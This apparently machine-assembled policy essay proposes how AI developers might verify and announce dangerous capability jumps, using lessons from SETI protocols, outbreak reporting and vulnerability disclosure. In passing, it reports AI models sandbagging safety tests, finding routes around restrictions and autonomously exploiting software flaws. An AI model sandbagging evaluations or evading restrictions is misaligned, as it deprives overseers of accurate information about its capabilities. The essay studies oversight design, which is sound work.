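# How to verify and announce a major AI capability breakthrough: lessons from SETI, pandemic reporting and vulnerability disclosure

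## The question, the three precedents and how far they fit AI

A capability jump is a finding that an AI system can do something important that earlier systems could not do or did far less well. The developer, the company or laboratory that trained the system, usually learns of the jump first because its staff test the model before anyone else can use it. They might find, for example, that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks without help, or can do most of the research needed to build its successor. For a while, nobody outside the developer would know. Governments, the people who defend those networks, rival developers and the public would all want to know, but they would want different information at different times, and some of them could use it to do harm.

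People in other fields have planned for discoveries with some of these features. Astronomers have a plan for announcing a signal from another civilisation, states have a duty to report dangerous disease outbreaks, and security researchers have a customary way of disclosing software flaws. Nobody designed these procedures for advanced AI, and each fits it well in some respects and badly in others.

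### Four decisions

The developer's staff have to decide whether the jump in capability is real and as large as it looks, whom to tell privately first, when to tell the public, and what to withhold, since a full account of how the model achieves it may help someone else do the same.

For some discoveries, confirming the finding and deciding what to release can safely be treated as a single decision about whether to publish. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). A beacon is a signal that shows only that somebody built a transmitter. Once astronomers confirm a beacon, they can publish everything, because the data contain nothing that anyone could exploit. If a signal carries usable knowledge, Garrett suggests that confirming its origin and deciding how to handle its content may need separate treatment. An AI capability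 jump nearly always resembles this second kind of signal.

The four decisions also interfere with one another. Each outside tester who checks the claim learns of it, so verification already involves some disclosure. A thorough check takes time, and a rival may find the same thing in the meantime. A developer may have good reason to delay publishing a result it is certain of, or to tell a few people the same day about one it is only half sure of.

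### Three older procedures

The term "post-detection protocol" comes from SETI and means a plan, agreed in advance, for checking, announcing and responding to a discovery. A committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body, maintains the best-known one. The academy adopted it in 1989, streamlined it in 2010 and ratified a new version in 2026, which it announced that June (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026). The protocol is voluntary and nobody signs it. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the drafting group considered formal signatories but decided to treat the text as the shared responsibility of the field. Nobody has used the protocol on a confirmed detection, because there has never been one. It is careful about verification. Under the text in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*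 (2026), discoverers should seek checks by several facilities and more than one organisation, using different instruments, before they report a confirmed detection to the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General.

Outbreak reporting has much more law behind it. In 1951 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), merged older sanitary conventions into one set of regulations. In 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, it overhauled them to cover hazards of every kind. The resulting International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, although the latest amended text applies to only 182 of them. Each country must report to WHO, through a designated national office, any event that may constitute an international emergency, whatever its origin, and must verify events that WHO has heard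 about through unofficial channels. This precedent is strongest on notification, the private report to a government or an international body, because an official who suspects something serious knows which office to contact and has a legal duty to do so while the event is still only a potential emergency.

Software security developed its procedure through practice. The person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling everyone else, and most software makers and researchers now accept that the maker should have some time to produce a fix before the details are published. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has acted as a go-between for such reports since 1988. Its *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes the process as a decision that each participant makes again and again, about how to act on the report and whom to bring in next, until no action or person remains. No single body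 runs the system, and it was mostly voluntary until recently, as the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers selling connected products in the European Union have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours, under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The procedure's main contribution is a way to warn defenders, the people who can reduce the harm, without alerting attackers.

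These precedents place few binding duties on a company with an unreleased model. The health regulations bind governments. The European reporting rule covers security flaws and incidents in products, not a laboratory's discovery that its model has a new skill. Any duty on an AI developer has to come from laws written for AI or from the developer's own promises.

### Proposals to copy SETI

Writers on AI have proposed copying SETI more explicitly than either of the other two precedents, but the comparison began as mockery. In 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Omaar (2023) replied in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* that preparing for it was as preposterous as preparing for an alien invasion.

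Daniel Castro uses the same comparison to make a constructive proposal in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*. Castro argues that the risks from aliens and from AI are alike in being "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic". Scientists searched for evidence of aliens, and governments did not let fear of them paralyse policy on radio or space exploration. The search led to the founding of the SETI Institute in 1984, with money from NASA and private donors. Castro concludes that policymakers should set up a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary. The institute would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, on tests and levels, and on what researchers should do if they find it. It would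 also be a clearing house for evidence, where developers could volunteer their results and whistleblowers could report colleagues who were hiding theirs.

Castro preferred this to two other models. Castro thought a scientific panel like the one on climate change would find too little consensus to give clear advice, and that an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would invite heavy regulation. Both would try to manage AGI before anyone knew whether it was possible.

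Castro's article is undated, but the proposal goes back at least to 6 December 2023, when Hodan Omaar put it to US senators in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023). Omaar presented SETI as a model that nobody had yet invoked for AI. Omaar was also more specific than Castro about notification, saying that the institute should draw up a protocol for "how and who to notify" if somebody develops AGI.

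Parts of Castro's plan are sound. Developers would no longer write the tests the world uses to judge their systems. The channel for whistleblowers also matters, because a company's employees may be the only people who could report a jump in capability in its early days. The plan's weakness is that everything else depends on developers choosing to cooperate.

The AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik made a similar case in the April 2025 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, in one of the three essays in Schneier, Sanders and colleagues (2025), *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side*. Their "SETI for AGI" has three stages: define AGI, detect it, and agree on how to deal with it. SETI researchers could begin with a fairly concrete target, narrowband radio signals that stand out from the cosmic background. AGI has no equivalent, so Begoli and Sadovnik want several disciplines, from measurement science to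 philosophy, to work out what "general" and "intelligence" mean before anyone claims a detection. They would then test along several dimensions, such as creative problem-solving and rapid learning. They warn that tests made for humans may mislead, since a machine can score very high on an IQ test yet fail at much simpler tasks, or can have abilities that no existing test measures. For the last stage, they want internationally recognised protocols modelled on SETI's, with the same emphasis on validation, transparency and cooperation between countries.

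Begoli and Sadovnik concede that the analogy "can go only so far". People would build AGI themselves, probably step by step, so detecting it might take years or even decades. Contact with aliens, however, would be outside human control and could come very suddenly.

Both proposals make the whole procedure depend on AGI, and they treat the difficulty this creates as only a first task to complete. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often argue from much the same evidence. A procedure that depends on that term might be triggered every month or never. It is much easier to check whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous task, and a finding that it can may matter a great deal whether or not anybody calls the model general.

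Castro's premise has also become less plausible. The article treats the danger as hypothetical and adds that the models of its day were not the ones causing existential fears. By September 2026 AI agents could use the internet and people's email on their own, and OpenAI had rewritten its safety rules after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident exposed what Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) called "aggressive rogue AI swarms". Axios also quoted Anthropic, another leading developer, as saying that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic had already asked that the world have the option to slow or pause development, warning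 that recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) might be closer than many believed. These events don't prove the extinction claim that Castro and Omaar were resisting. But people can want a procedure for capability jumps without believing that claim, because AI developers already have systems whose abilities surprise them, whereas astronomers are still waiting for a first signal.

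In a newer proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calls for a standards body to review new models. The body would use benchmark scores to identify the most advanced models, rather than search for AGI, and would review them for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but passing the review could later become a condition of deployment in the United States. This would give outside reviewers access to the model itself, which Castro's clearing house would not necessarily do. But the review is timed to the release date, and a developer may discover a jump in capability, and start using the model internally, well before the review begins.

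### Where AI differs from the precedents

Unlike astronomers who detect a signal, AI developers build and sell what they announce, which gives them reasons to exaggerate a jump in capability and sometimes reasons to keep quiet about one. For years, OpenAI's contract with its investor Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to a press report of December 2024, the two companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under any definition, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. In October 2025 they agreed that an "independent expert panel", in the words of OpenAI's announcement, would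 verify any declaration, so that OpenAI would not be the only judge of its own claim. New terms in April 2026 made the remaining payments independent of technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The panel seems never to have had a declaration to judge.

The developer also controls access to the model. Garrett notes that once astronomers announce a confirmed signal, any adequately equipped facility can record it. But an outside checker of an unreleased model needs the developer's permission and probably its computers. Independent checking, seemingly the easiest part of the SETI procedure to copy, therefore requires an agreement that SETI researchers never had to negotiate.

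A laboratory that learns an AI capability is possible can set out to build it, whereas an observatory cannot create a second alien civilisation. SETI thinking has nevertheless moved closer to the AI case. Other scholars had argued that secrecy was pointless because no state could monopolise contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. Garrett replies that if a signal held useful knowledge, states and companies would race to decode and apply it first, even though all of them could receive it, and compares this race to competition over AI. The SETI protocols would not bind these states or companies.

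A new capability is also usable at once. Detecting a beacon or an outbreak gives no one a new tool. A software flaw is more similar to a capability, since anyone who learns the details can use them in an attack that day. But flawed software usually has an owner who can repair it, while a capability may have no such owner. CERT/CC faced an earlier form of this problem when it warned that attackers could fool any classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the researchers who had described the method did not run the affected systems and there was no list of the companies that did. The developer of a new AI capability can restrict its own model, but those who need to prepare may be thousands of hospitals, banks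 and software maintainers that have never dealt with the developer.

Garrett accepts that releasing exploitable content is irreversible, but still concludes that openness should remain the default because secrecy carries greater risks. That conclusion applies only partly to AI. Keeping an alien signal secret achieves little when anyone with a good enough antenna can pick it up, whereas a developer can keep a model and its training methods private, at least until somebody else works them out. The case for openness is much stronger for announcing that a capability jump has happened than for publishing how to repeat it.

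The most practical trouble may come from the gradual change that Begoli and Sadovnik concede. A model may do a task once in fifty attempts in March, once in five in June, and reliably in August after someone writes better software around it, and none of these results is obviously the discovery. By Garrett's account, astronomers might also recognise the content of a signal in stages, first as structure, then as a stream of symbols, and only much later as meaning. But they would still have a signal on a known date. A developer whose model improves a little every week has no such date unless someone has written down beforehand which result will count.

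## Deciding which AI results need the procedure

A developer has to write down its trigger, the condition that starts the procedure, before anyone knows the result. Once the result exists, a launch date or funding round may depend on how it is judged, and the people judging it will have grown used to the model. Staff who watched a success rate rise slowly for six months may find the last increase unremarkable, while an outsider who last checked six months earlier would be alarmed. Outsiders also need to be able to read the trigger beforehand if they are to hold the developer to it.

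A trigger can go off over routine progress, or it can miss a real jump. False alarms waste outside testers' time, and officials who receive enough of them will stop paying attention. After a miss, hospitals and software maintainers may first hear of the danger when somebody attacks them. Early on, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, since a mistaken private call to a government office does very little. A mistaken public announcement does much more harm than a mistaken call, which is a reason to set a low bar for private steps and a higher one for public statements.

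### Four questions about an outbreak

The health regulations have a low bar of this kind. Their Annex 2, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, is a flow chart for officials who have learned of a possible threat. Four diseases bypass its questions. A state must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild-type virus or human influenza from a new subtype. For other events of potential international concern, including those whose cause nobody knows, officials ask:

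- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will reach other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

A state that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO. Under Article 6 of the regulations, in the amended text from the Council of the European Union, it has 24 hours from its assessment to do so. A state with fewer than two yes answers need not report yet, but the WHO chart directs officials to "reassess when more information becomes available".

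Officials can answer yes to any two of the questions without a diagnosis, which is useful when the illness is new. A mild but strange illness that is likely to cross borders qualifies, and so does a familiar disease that is serious and likely to spread. The annex also breaks the broad questions into smaller ones. The answer on travel and trade is yes if similar events led to restrictions in the past, if the suspected source is an exported product, if the event happened at an international gathering or in a busy tourist area, or if foreign officials or international media have already asked about it. Because those enquiries count towards the two yes answers, a state finds it harder to stay silent about the event.

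Words like "serious" and "significant" still leave a lot to judgement. The British government's protocol for communicating with WHO, *International Health Regulations 2005*, treats clear and unclear cases differently. Once laboratories confirm a listed disease, the national office gets approval from the health department and notifies WHO. If the office strongly suspects such a disease but has no laboratory confirmation, it may talk to WHO. For everything else, the office and disease experts make an initial judgement of the likely international impact. An AI developer could likewise keep a short list of results that always require the procedure and a set of questions for assessing unexpected ones.

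### The Rio scale

Astronomers use a number where health officials use yes or no. According to IAA SETI's *The Rio Scale*, the scale borrows heavily from the Torino scale of 1997, which rates an asteroid by the damage it would do and the probability that it will hit Earth. The Rio scale rates a claimed detection of extraterrestrial intelligence in a similar way. GeekWire gave the formula when researchers revised the scale:

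R = Q × δ

Q is the significance of the claim if true, and δ (delta) is its credibility. In the original version, Q is the sum of three scores: up to 6 points for the kind of phenomenon, up to 5 for how astronomers found it and whether they can observe it again, and up to 4 for how close it is. Credibility runs from 0 for an obvious fake to 4/6 for a claim beyond doubt, so R runs from 0 to 10.

Planet Pailly's *Sciency Words* (2019) gives an example of a claim that would do badly: odd infrared radiation, perhaps the heat of an alien megastructure, in archival data from the 1970s, coming from the Triangulum Galaxy. On the original tables it earns the minimum of one point each for phenomenon, discovery and distance, so Q is 3. If experts think the claim possible but in need of checking, δ is 2/6 and R is 1. Even if all doubt vanished, R would only be 2. By contrast, a message addressed to Earth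 from inside the solar system, which a SETI search could pick up repeatedly, would reach 15 × 4/6 = 10 once nobody doubted it. (Both scores are illustrations, not published ratings.)

Jill Tarter, co-founder of the SETI Institute, compared the scale to the Richter scale for earthquakes, where seismologists report a number at once and refine it as data come in. The same approach would suit AI announcements. A developer could publish a provisional rating on the first day, with a low score for credibility because only its own staff had run the tests, and raise or lower the rating after outsiders had tried to reproduce the result.

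The formula would work badly as a trigger, though. Multiplying by credibility pushes the score of every unchecked claim towards zero, however important the claim is, and claims gain credibility mostly through checking. A developer that waited for a high score before calling in outside testers might wait forever. The four health questions avoid this problem because a state must report an event even if it is only a possible emergency.

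### A trigger worth billions: the AGI clause

The clause that tied Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's achievement of AGI is the best-known trigger in the AI industry, and it failed. Willison traces its history to OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019, when Microsoft invested, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition may be adequate for a mission statement, but as a contract term it did not specify which work to count, how much of it is "most", or who would decide.

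The companies reportedly agreed in 2023 on a numerical test, about $100 billion in profit, but it measured earning power rather than capability. A model could help somebody build a weapon without earning anything, and a company could make $100 billion by selling fairly modest tools to enough customers. Even with a number, applying the test required a forecast, because it reportedly depended on whether the systems could generate the profits.

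The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the terms OpenAI published, revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. But the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a false claim but could not address a result that OpenAI had kept to itself. This was reasonable for the contract, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI. A developer with a dangerous capability may stand to gain by saying nothing, and a panel that has to wait for the developer's announcement would be of little use.

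In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition and the process were unchanged. The terms of 27 April apparently ended the clause. They set fixed dates instead, with Microsoft's licence running through 2032 and OpenAI's payments through 2030.

 

Besides the problem with the wording, billions of dollars depended on a single yes or no, so each side had reason to fight over every term. People will agree more easily on a trigger that only starts a check, because much less depends on it.

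### What the developers have written down

The leading developers' safety frameworks contain narrower triggers called capability thresholds. Each is a level of ability in a particular dangerous field at which the company promises extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, from 17 April. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026, although it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

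All three companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. Only OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic also has one for AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and Google has an exploratory one for manipulating people's beliefs. The table compares the highest thresholds for automated AI research.

| Developer | What counts as crossing | What the company then has to do | What it discloses |
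|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | Carry out ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and assess its models' alignment; delay development only in certain competitive situations | Regular risk reports every three to six months, with outside review; an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
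| OpenAI | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | Test findings with each frontier release |
| Google | Models can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Secure the model, and approve a written safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use | It "aims" to inform governments if the risk is material and unmitigated |

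OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing its findings with each release. But a release can come long after the discovery, which is a problem for any disclosure tied to a product calendar. Anthropic's 30-day rule avoids this because the period starts when the company reaches a conclusion about a model, even if only its own staff are using it. The rule applies to sabotage and automated research, and Anthropic may redact what it publishes.

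Google's provision looks most like an outbreak notification, but it depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. If Google decides its safeguards are good enough, the provision gives it no reason to tell a government that the capability exists. A health ministry that used this rule could keep quiet about an outbreak it believed it had contained. Google's "alert thresholds" do provide a useful early warning. They are set slightly below the critical levels in case a model reaches those levels before the next full assessment.

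OpenAI has already had to use "Critical", its highest threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised tests with government agencies. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released the model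 two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The trigger worked here because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule the level out. If it had waited for proof, it would have started more than three weeks later. Its next steps are harder to judge, because the framework requires the company to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under the new controls and decided for itself which controls were adequate. The same discovery at Google would have required safeguards before outside release but not before further development, and at Anthropic it would have crossed no cyber threshold.

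Anthropic's experience is the best argument against relying too much on fixed thresholds. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that they might miss new risks or set off needless alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often. It has since revised its definition of automated research twice, in April and July 2026, and concedes in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was finding it increasingly hard to say confidently that a model fell short of an earlier version of that threshold, and its assessments were more subjective than it liked. So it began writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is much easier to make than a judgment about whether a model could replace a research department.

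The promised consequences have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower commitment, arguing that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. Outsiders get limited assurance from a trigger that the company can rewrite as the trigger gets close. Anthropic does publish each change and the reason for it, so they can at least see what is different.

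Even a well-chosen threshold won't trigger the procedure if the tests are too weak to show that a model has crossed it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. A developer that sees either problem should treat a low score as inconclusive.

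### The four questions, adapted to AI

The following adaptation of Annex 2 is an illustration. No company or government uses it.

- Could the capability cause serious harm?
- Is it unexpected, given the trend?
- Could others reproduce it soon?
- Do people outside the company need to act?

Two yes answers would start outside verification and private notification. They would not oblige anyone to hold a press conference.

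Suppose a new model beats the record on a general science test by four points. The score does no harm in itself, and it is no surprise if the record falls every few months. Rivals will probably match it soon, but nobody outside the developer needs to act. With only one yes, the developer carries on and reassesses if it learns more.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can break into widely used software. Experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Serious harm is plainly possible, and the software's maintainers need to repair the flaws. Other developers could probably train a similar model before long. People might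 disagree about whether the result was unexpected, since OpenAI had already rated its previous model one level below Critical, but the other three answers are enough to call for the procedure.

Astra's record score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, is harder to classify. The score might have been misleading, but the procedure still starts because serious harm is possible and others could probably achieve the same result. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

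The adapted rule is too broad. Other developers can eventually reproduce most AI results, so the answer to the third question will nearly always be yes, and one more yes is then enough. A model that unexpectedly proved a famous theorem would trigger the procedure even though nobody needed a private warning. One fix is to require that at least one of the two yes answers concern serious harm or the need for outsiders to act. This would exclude the theorem but still cover both Astra results.

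Judging whether a result is surprising also takes some preparation, because almost any score can seem to fit the trend in hindsight. Before each round of tests, the developer could record a forecast and the score that would count as unexpected. For example, it could predict that the next model will complete between 20% and 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and treat anything above 45% as unexpected.

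## How SETI researchers plan to check and announce a detection

Once a result meets the trigger, somebody has to check it and decide whom to tell and in what order. Astronomers wrote down steps for this in the 1980s and have revised them twice. Several false alarms since then have shown how people actually behave when a signal looks promising.

### From 1989 to 2026

In 1985 Allan Goodman of Georgetown University proposed a four-step code of conduct, which included diplomatic immunity for any visiting aliens. Two years later NASA's John Billingham convened a meeting on the subject in Brighton, and Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat, combined the various ideas into one document, as Cooper and Hanks recount in *New SETI Protocols* (2025). Radar and other human transmissions had already fooled SETI researchers. In May 1989 *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor,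 predicted that the document would stop enthusiasts and self-serving claimants from exploiting such false alarms if everyone followed it.

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) sets out how its signatories would handle a possible detection. The discoverer would first check that extraterrestrial intelligence was the most plausible explanation. The discoverer would then privately tell the other signatories, so that they could look for the signal from other sites, and the relevant national authorities. No signatory would announce anything until they had settled whether the evidence was credible. After that, the discoverer would inform the world's observatories, the UN Secretary-General and the public.

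The academy's SETI group unanimously adopted a shorter version in Prague on 30 September 2010. The text, which the SETI Institute still hosts, no longer required discoverers to tell their national authorities. Discoverers did not have to disclose their checks and were to avoid premature disclosures, but they had to answer journalists promptly and honestly. Organisations could still sign, and the SETI League (2010), a membership group, did so two days later but noted that the provisions were not binding.

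Work on the third version of the SETI protocols began in 2022. In spring 2025 the drafters asked the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics for comments, and about 15% of the members replied. That August they sent a new draft to over 350 people, including early-career researchers and about 25 experts in space law. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 responses to the main form. Of the 27 people who rated the draft as a whole, over 70% gave it at least 8 out of 10. The committee approved the text in a vote in December 2025 and January 2026, with what the paper calls a very high approval rate, and the academy's trustees then adopted it. The academy said in its press release that more than 350 researchers were involved in the update, though few of the people who were sent the draft responded.

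Under the 1989 rules, the academy kept a list of parties, so outsiders could find out which observatories had promised to follow the rules. There is no such list now because the drafters decided against institutional signatories.

### The 2026 procedure, step by step

The academy's current version, dated 1 June, is called *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). Its first step is for several facilities and organisations to check the detection independently. A faulty receiver or a nearby transmitter may produce a false signal at one telescope, but it is unlikely to affect another on a different continent. Cooper and Hanks explain that if the evidence is in archived data, such as an odd heat source in a space telescope's images, several groups should analyse the data independently. The declaration qualifies these checks with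 "ideally", so they are a goal rather than a condition.

Discoverers have no duty to disclose anything while they are checking. If rumours spread, they may need to discuss their work to correct them, and they should label speculation as speculation. If a candidate they have already reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should say so promptly and clearly. Scientists may refuse to talk to the media as long as their institution provides updates, and the institution should protect them from harassment. The guidance no longer includes the 2010 warning against premature disclosure or the advice to rate candidates on the Rio scale.

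A detection counts as confirmed when the other investigators agree and the discoverers judge the certainty credible. There is no numerical standard, so much depends on the discoverers' judgement. They should then report promptly and fully to the public, the scientific community and the UN Secretary-General. They should have the "opportunity" to make the first public announcement, which the 1989 text called a privilege. A peer-reviewed report should contain the data, the analysis and any information found in the signal. Peer review can take months, and the drafters did not say whether a "prompt" announcement has to wait for it.

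Afterwards, astronomers should keep monitoring the source and store the data in at least two repositories in different places, with tamper-proof records. They should also seek international protection for the signal's radio frequency. A standing subcommittee that includes lawyers, ethicists and social scientists would advise on the wider consequences.

Nobody should reply to the signal before consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies. Both the 1989 and 2026 texts leave the details of those consultations to a separate agreement. The academy produced a *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which would have put the question to the UN's outer space committee. But researchers disagreed so strongly over whether to send messages at all that they never completed it.

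### How real candidates went

In late June 1997, a SETI Institute team using a radio telescope in West Virginia picked up a narrowband signal, a kind that only transmitters make. For hours, the signal vanished whenever they pointed the telescope away from the target star and returned when they pointed it back. A second antenna in Georgia, which the team normally used to verify signals, was out of service. According to Air & Space's *Aliens on Line 1*, some staff read the 1989 declaration while they waited for the star to rise again. They considered calling an observatory in Europe or Australia, but weren't confident enough in the signal.

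Half a day into the episode, a New York Times reporter called Seth Shostak to ask about the signal. In *Media Reaction to a SETI Success*, Shostak (1997) suspects that the news had spread through an innocent phone call to a third party. He promised to get back to the reporter, and within six hours told him that the source was probably a satellite. It was SOHO, a solar observatory about a million miles from Earth. The newspaper ran no story on the false alarm.

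Shostak concluded that news of a real signal would leak before anyone had confirmed it. He also doubted that the discoverers could make sure they were the first to announce it. In 1996, NASA planned a press conference about possible fossils in a Martian meteorite, but the story leaked the day before. The scientists who had done the work were under embargo, so Shostak and another outsider discussed it on television instead.

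Speculation about aliens at Boyajian's Star (KIC 8462852) became news without a leak. The star sometimes dims by up to 20% for days at a time. Tabetha Boyajian, then a researcher at Yale, submitted a paper on it on 11 September 2015. According to EarthSky, hardly anyone noticed until 13 October, when Ross Andersen reported in The Atlantic's *The Most Mysterious Star in Our Galaxy* that SETI scientists wanted a closer look. An alien megastructure was among the candidate explanations until colour measurements ruled it out. A solid object blocks all colours of light equally, while fine dust blocks blue light more than red. *The First Post-Kepler Brightness Dips of KIC 8462852* (2018) reported that four new dips in 2017 showed the pattern expected of dust. The star's slower fading also fitted dust, according to *The KIC 8462852 Light Curve From 2015.75 to 2018.18* (2018), which drew on more than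 19,000 images. The declaration could have done little here, because the observations were already public and only the speculation about them was new.

A Russian team kept a candidate signal to itself for too long. The team recorded the signal on 15 May 2015 from the direction of the star HD 164595. It spent about a year estimating the noise level and e-mailed other SETI researchers only in August 2016, according to Air & Space's *So You've Heard a Potential Alien Signal*. Shostak told ABC News that the team should have asked others to confirm the signal at the start. The team had looked 39 times and seen it once, and the SETI Institute found nothing when it looked. After excited news coverage, the Russian Academy of Sciences announced that the signal was most probably terrestrial, New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported.

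### BLC-1

The most instructive case is BLC-1, or "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1", named after a privately funded search. On 29 April 2019 the Parkes telescope in Australia was watching Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for flares. Nobody searched the recording for alien signals until the following year. In late October 2020 Shane Smith, an undergraduate intern, found a narrow signal near 982 megahertz that had lasted about five hours. It appeared in five half-hour observations of the star and seemed to be absent whenever the telescope pointed elsewhere. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and Sheikh, 2021) calls it one of the most compelling candidates to date.

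The Guardian broke the story on 18 December 2020, less than two months after Smith's find and about ten months before the analysis appeared in a journal. The SETI Institute's *Did Proxima Centauri Just Call to Say Hello?*, by the astronomer Franck M., blamed a Breakthrough Listen scientist for the leak. Centauri Dreams' *On Astronomical Accidents, and the Proxima Centauri ‘Signal’ that Wasn’t* (2024) describes how its writer heard the news privately, in a late-night phone call from a friend working on a sister project.

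The team handled the leak well. Its leader, Andrew Siemion, said in Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri* that "we cannot yet explain it", and Pete Worden, who ran the parent organisation, put the chance of a human cause at about 99.9%. Journalists therefore got an honest account of the uncertainty from the people who knew the data, roughly as the 2026 text now recommends.

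*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team pointed Parkes at the star again in November 2020 and in April and May 2021 and found nothing. The explanation came from the original 2019 data, which they searched for other signals whose frequency had drifted in proportion to BLC-1's. Their software had rejected 111 such signals as interference because they also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star. By eye, 36 of these looked strikingly like BLC-1. Three of them were separated from it in frequency by multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, which is typical of the clocks inside ordinary electronics. BLC-1 was produced by human signals mixing together. It was faint, varied in strength, and happened to fade each time the telescope turned away. The team never identified the device responsible.

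Franck M. asked why the team did not alert other astronomers at once to confirm the signal. But the signal was 18 months old when Smith found it, so other telescopes could only have looked for a repeat. Sharing the recording might have helped more, since an outsider might have spotted the lookalikes sooner.

Sheikh and colleagues turned their work into a ten-step checklist. It starts by checking whether the instruments were working and includes a search for similar signals at other frequencies. Earlier searches had relied heavily on observing the same target again. They also recommended observing a target from two sites at once, which would have exposed BLC-1 as a false alarm on the first day. On the revised Rio scale, they gave BLC-1 a significance of 7 but a credibility of 0.00001, for an overall score of zero. They complained that the scale barely distinguishes between signals at the low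 end, where nearly all actual candidates fall.

### Criticisms and replies

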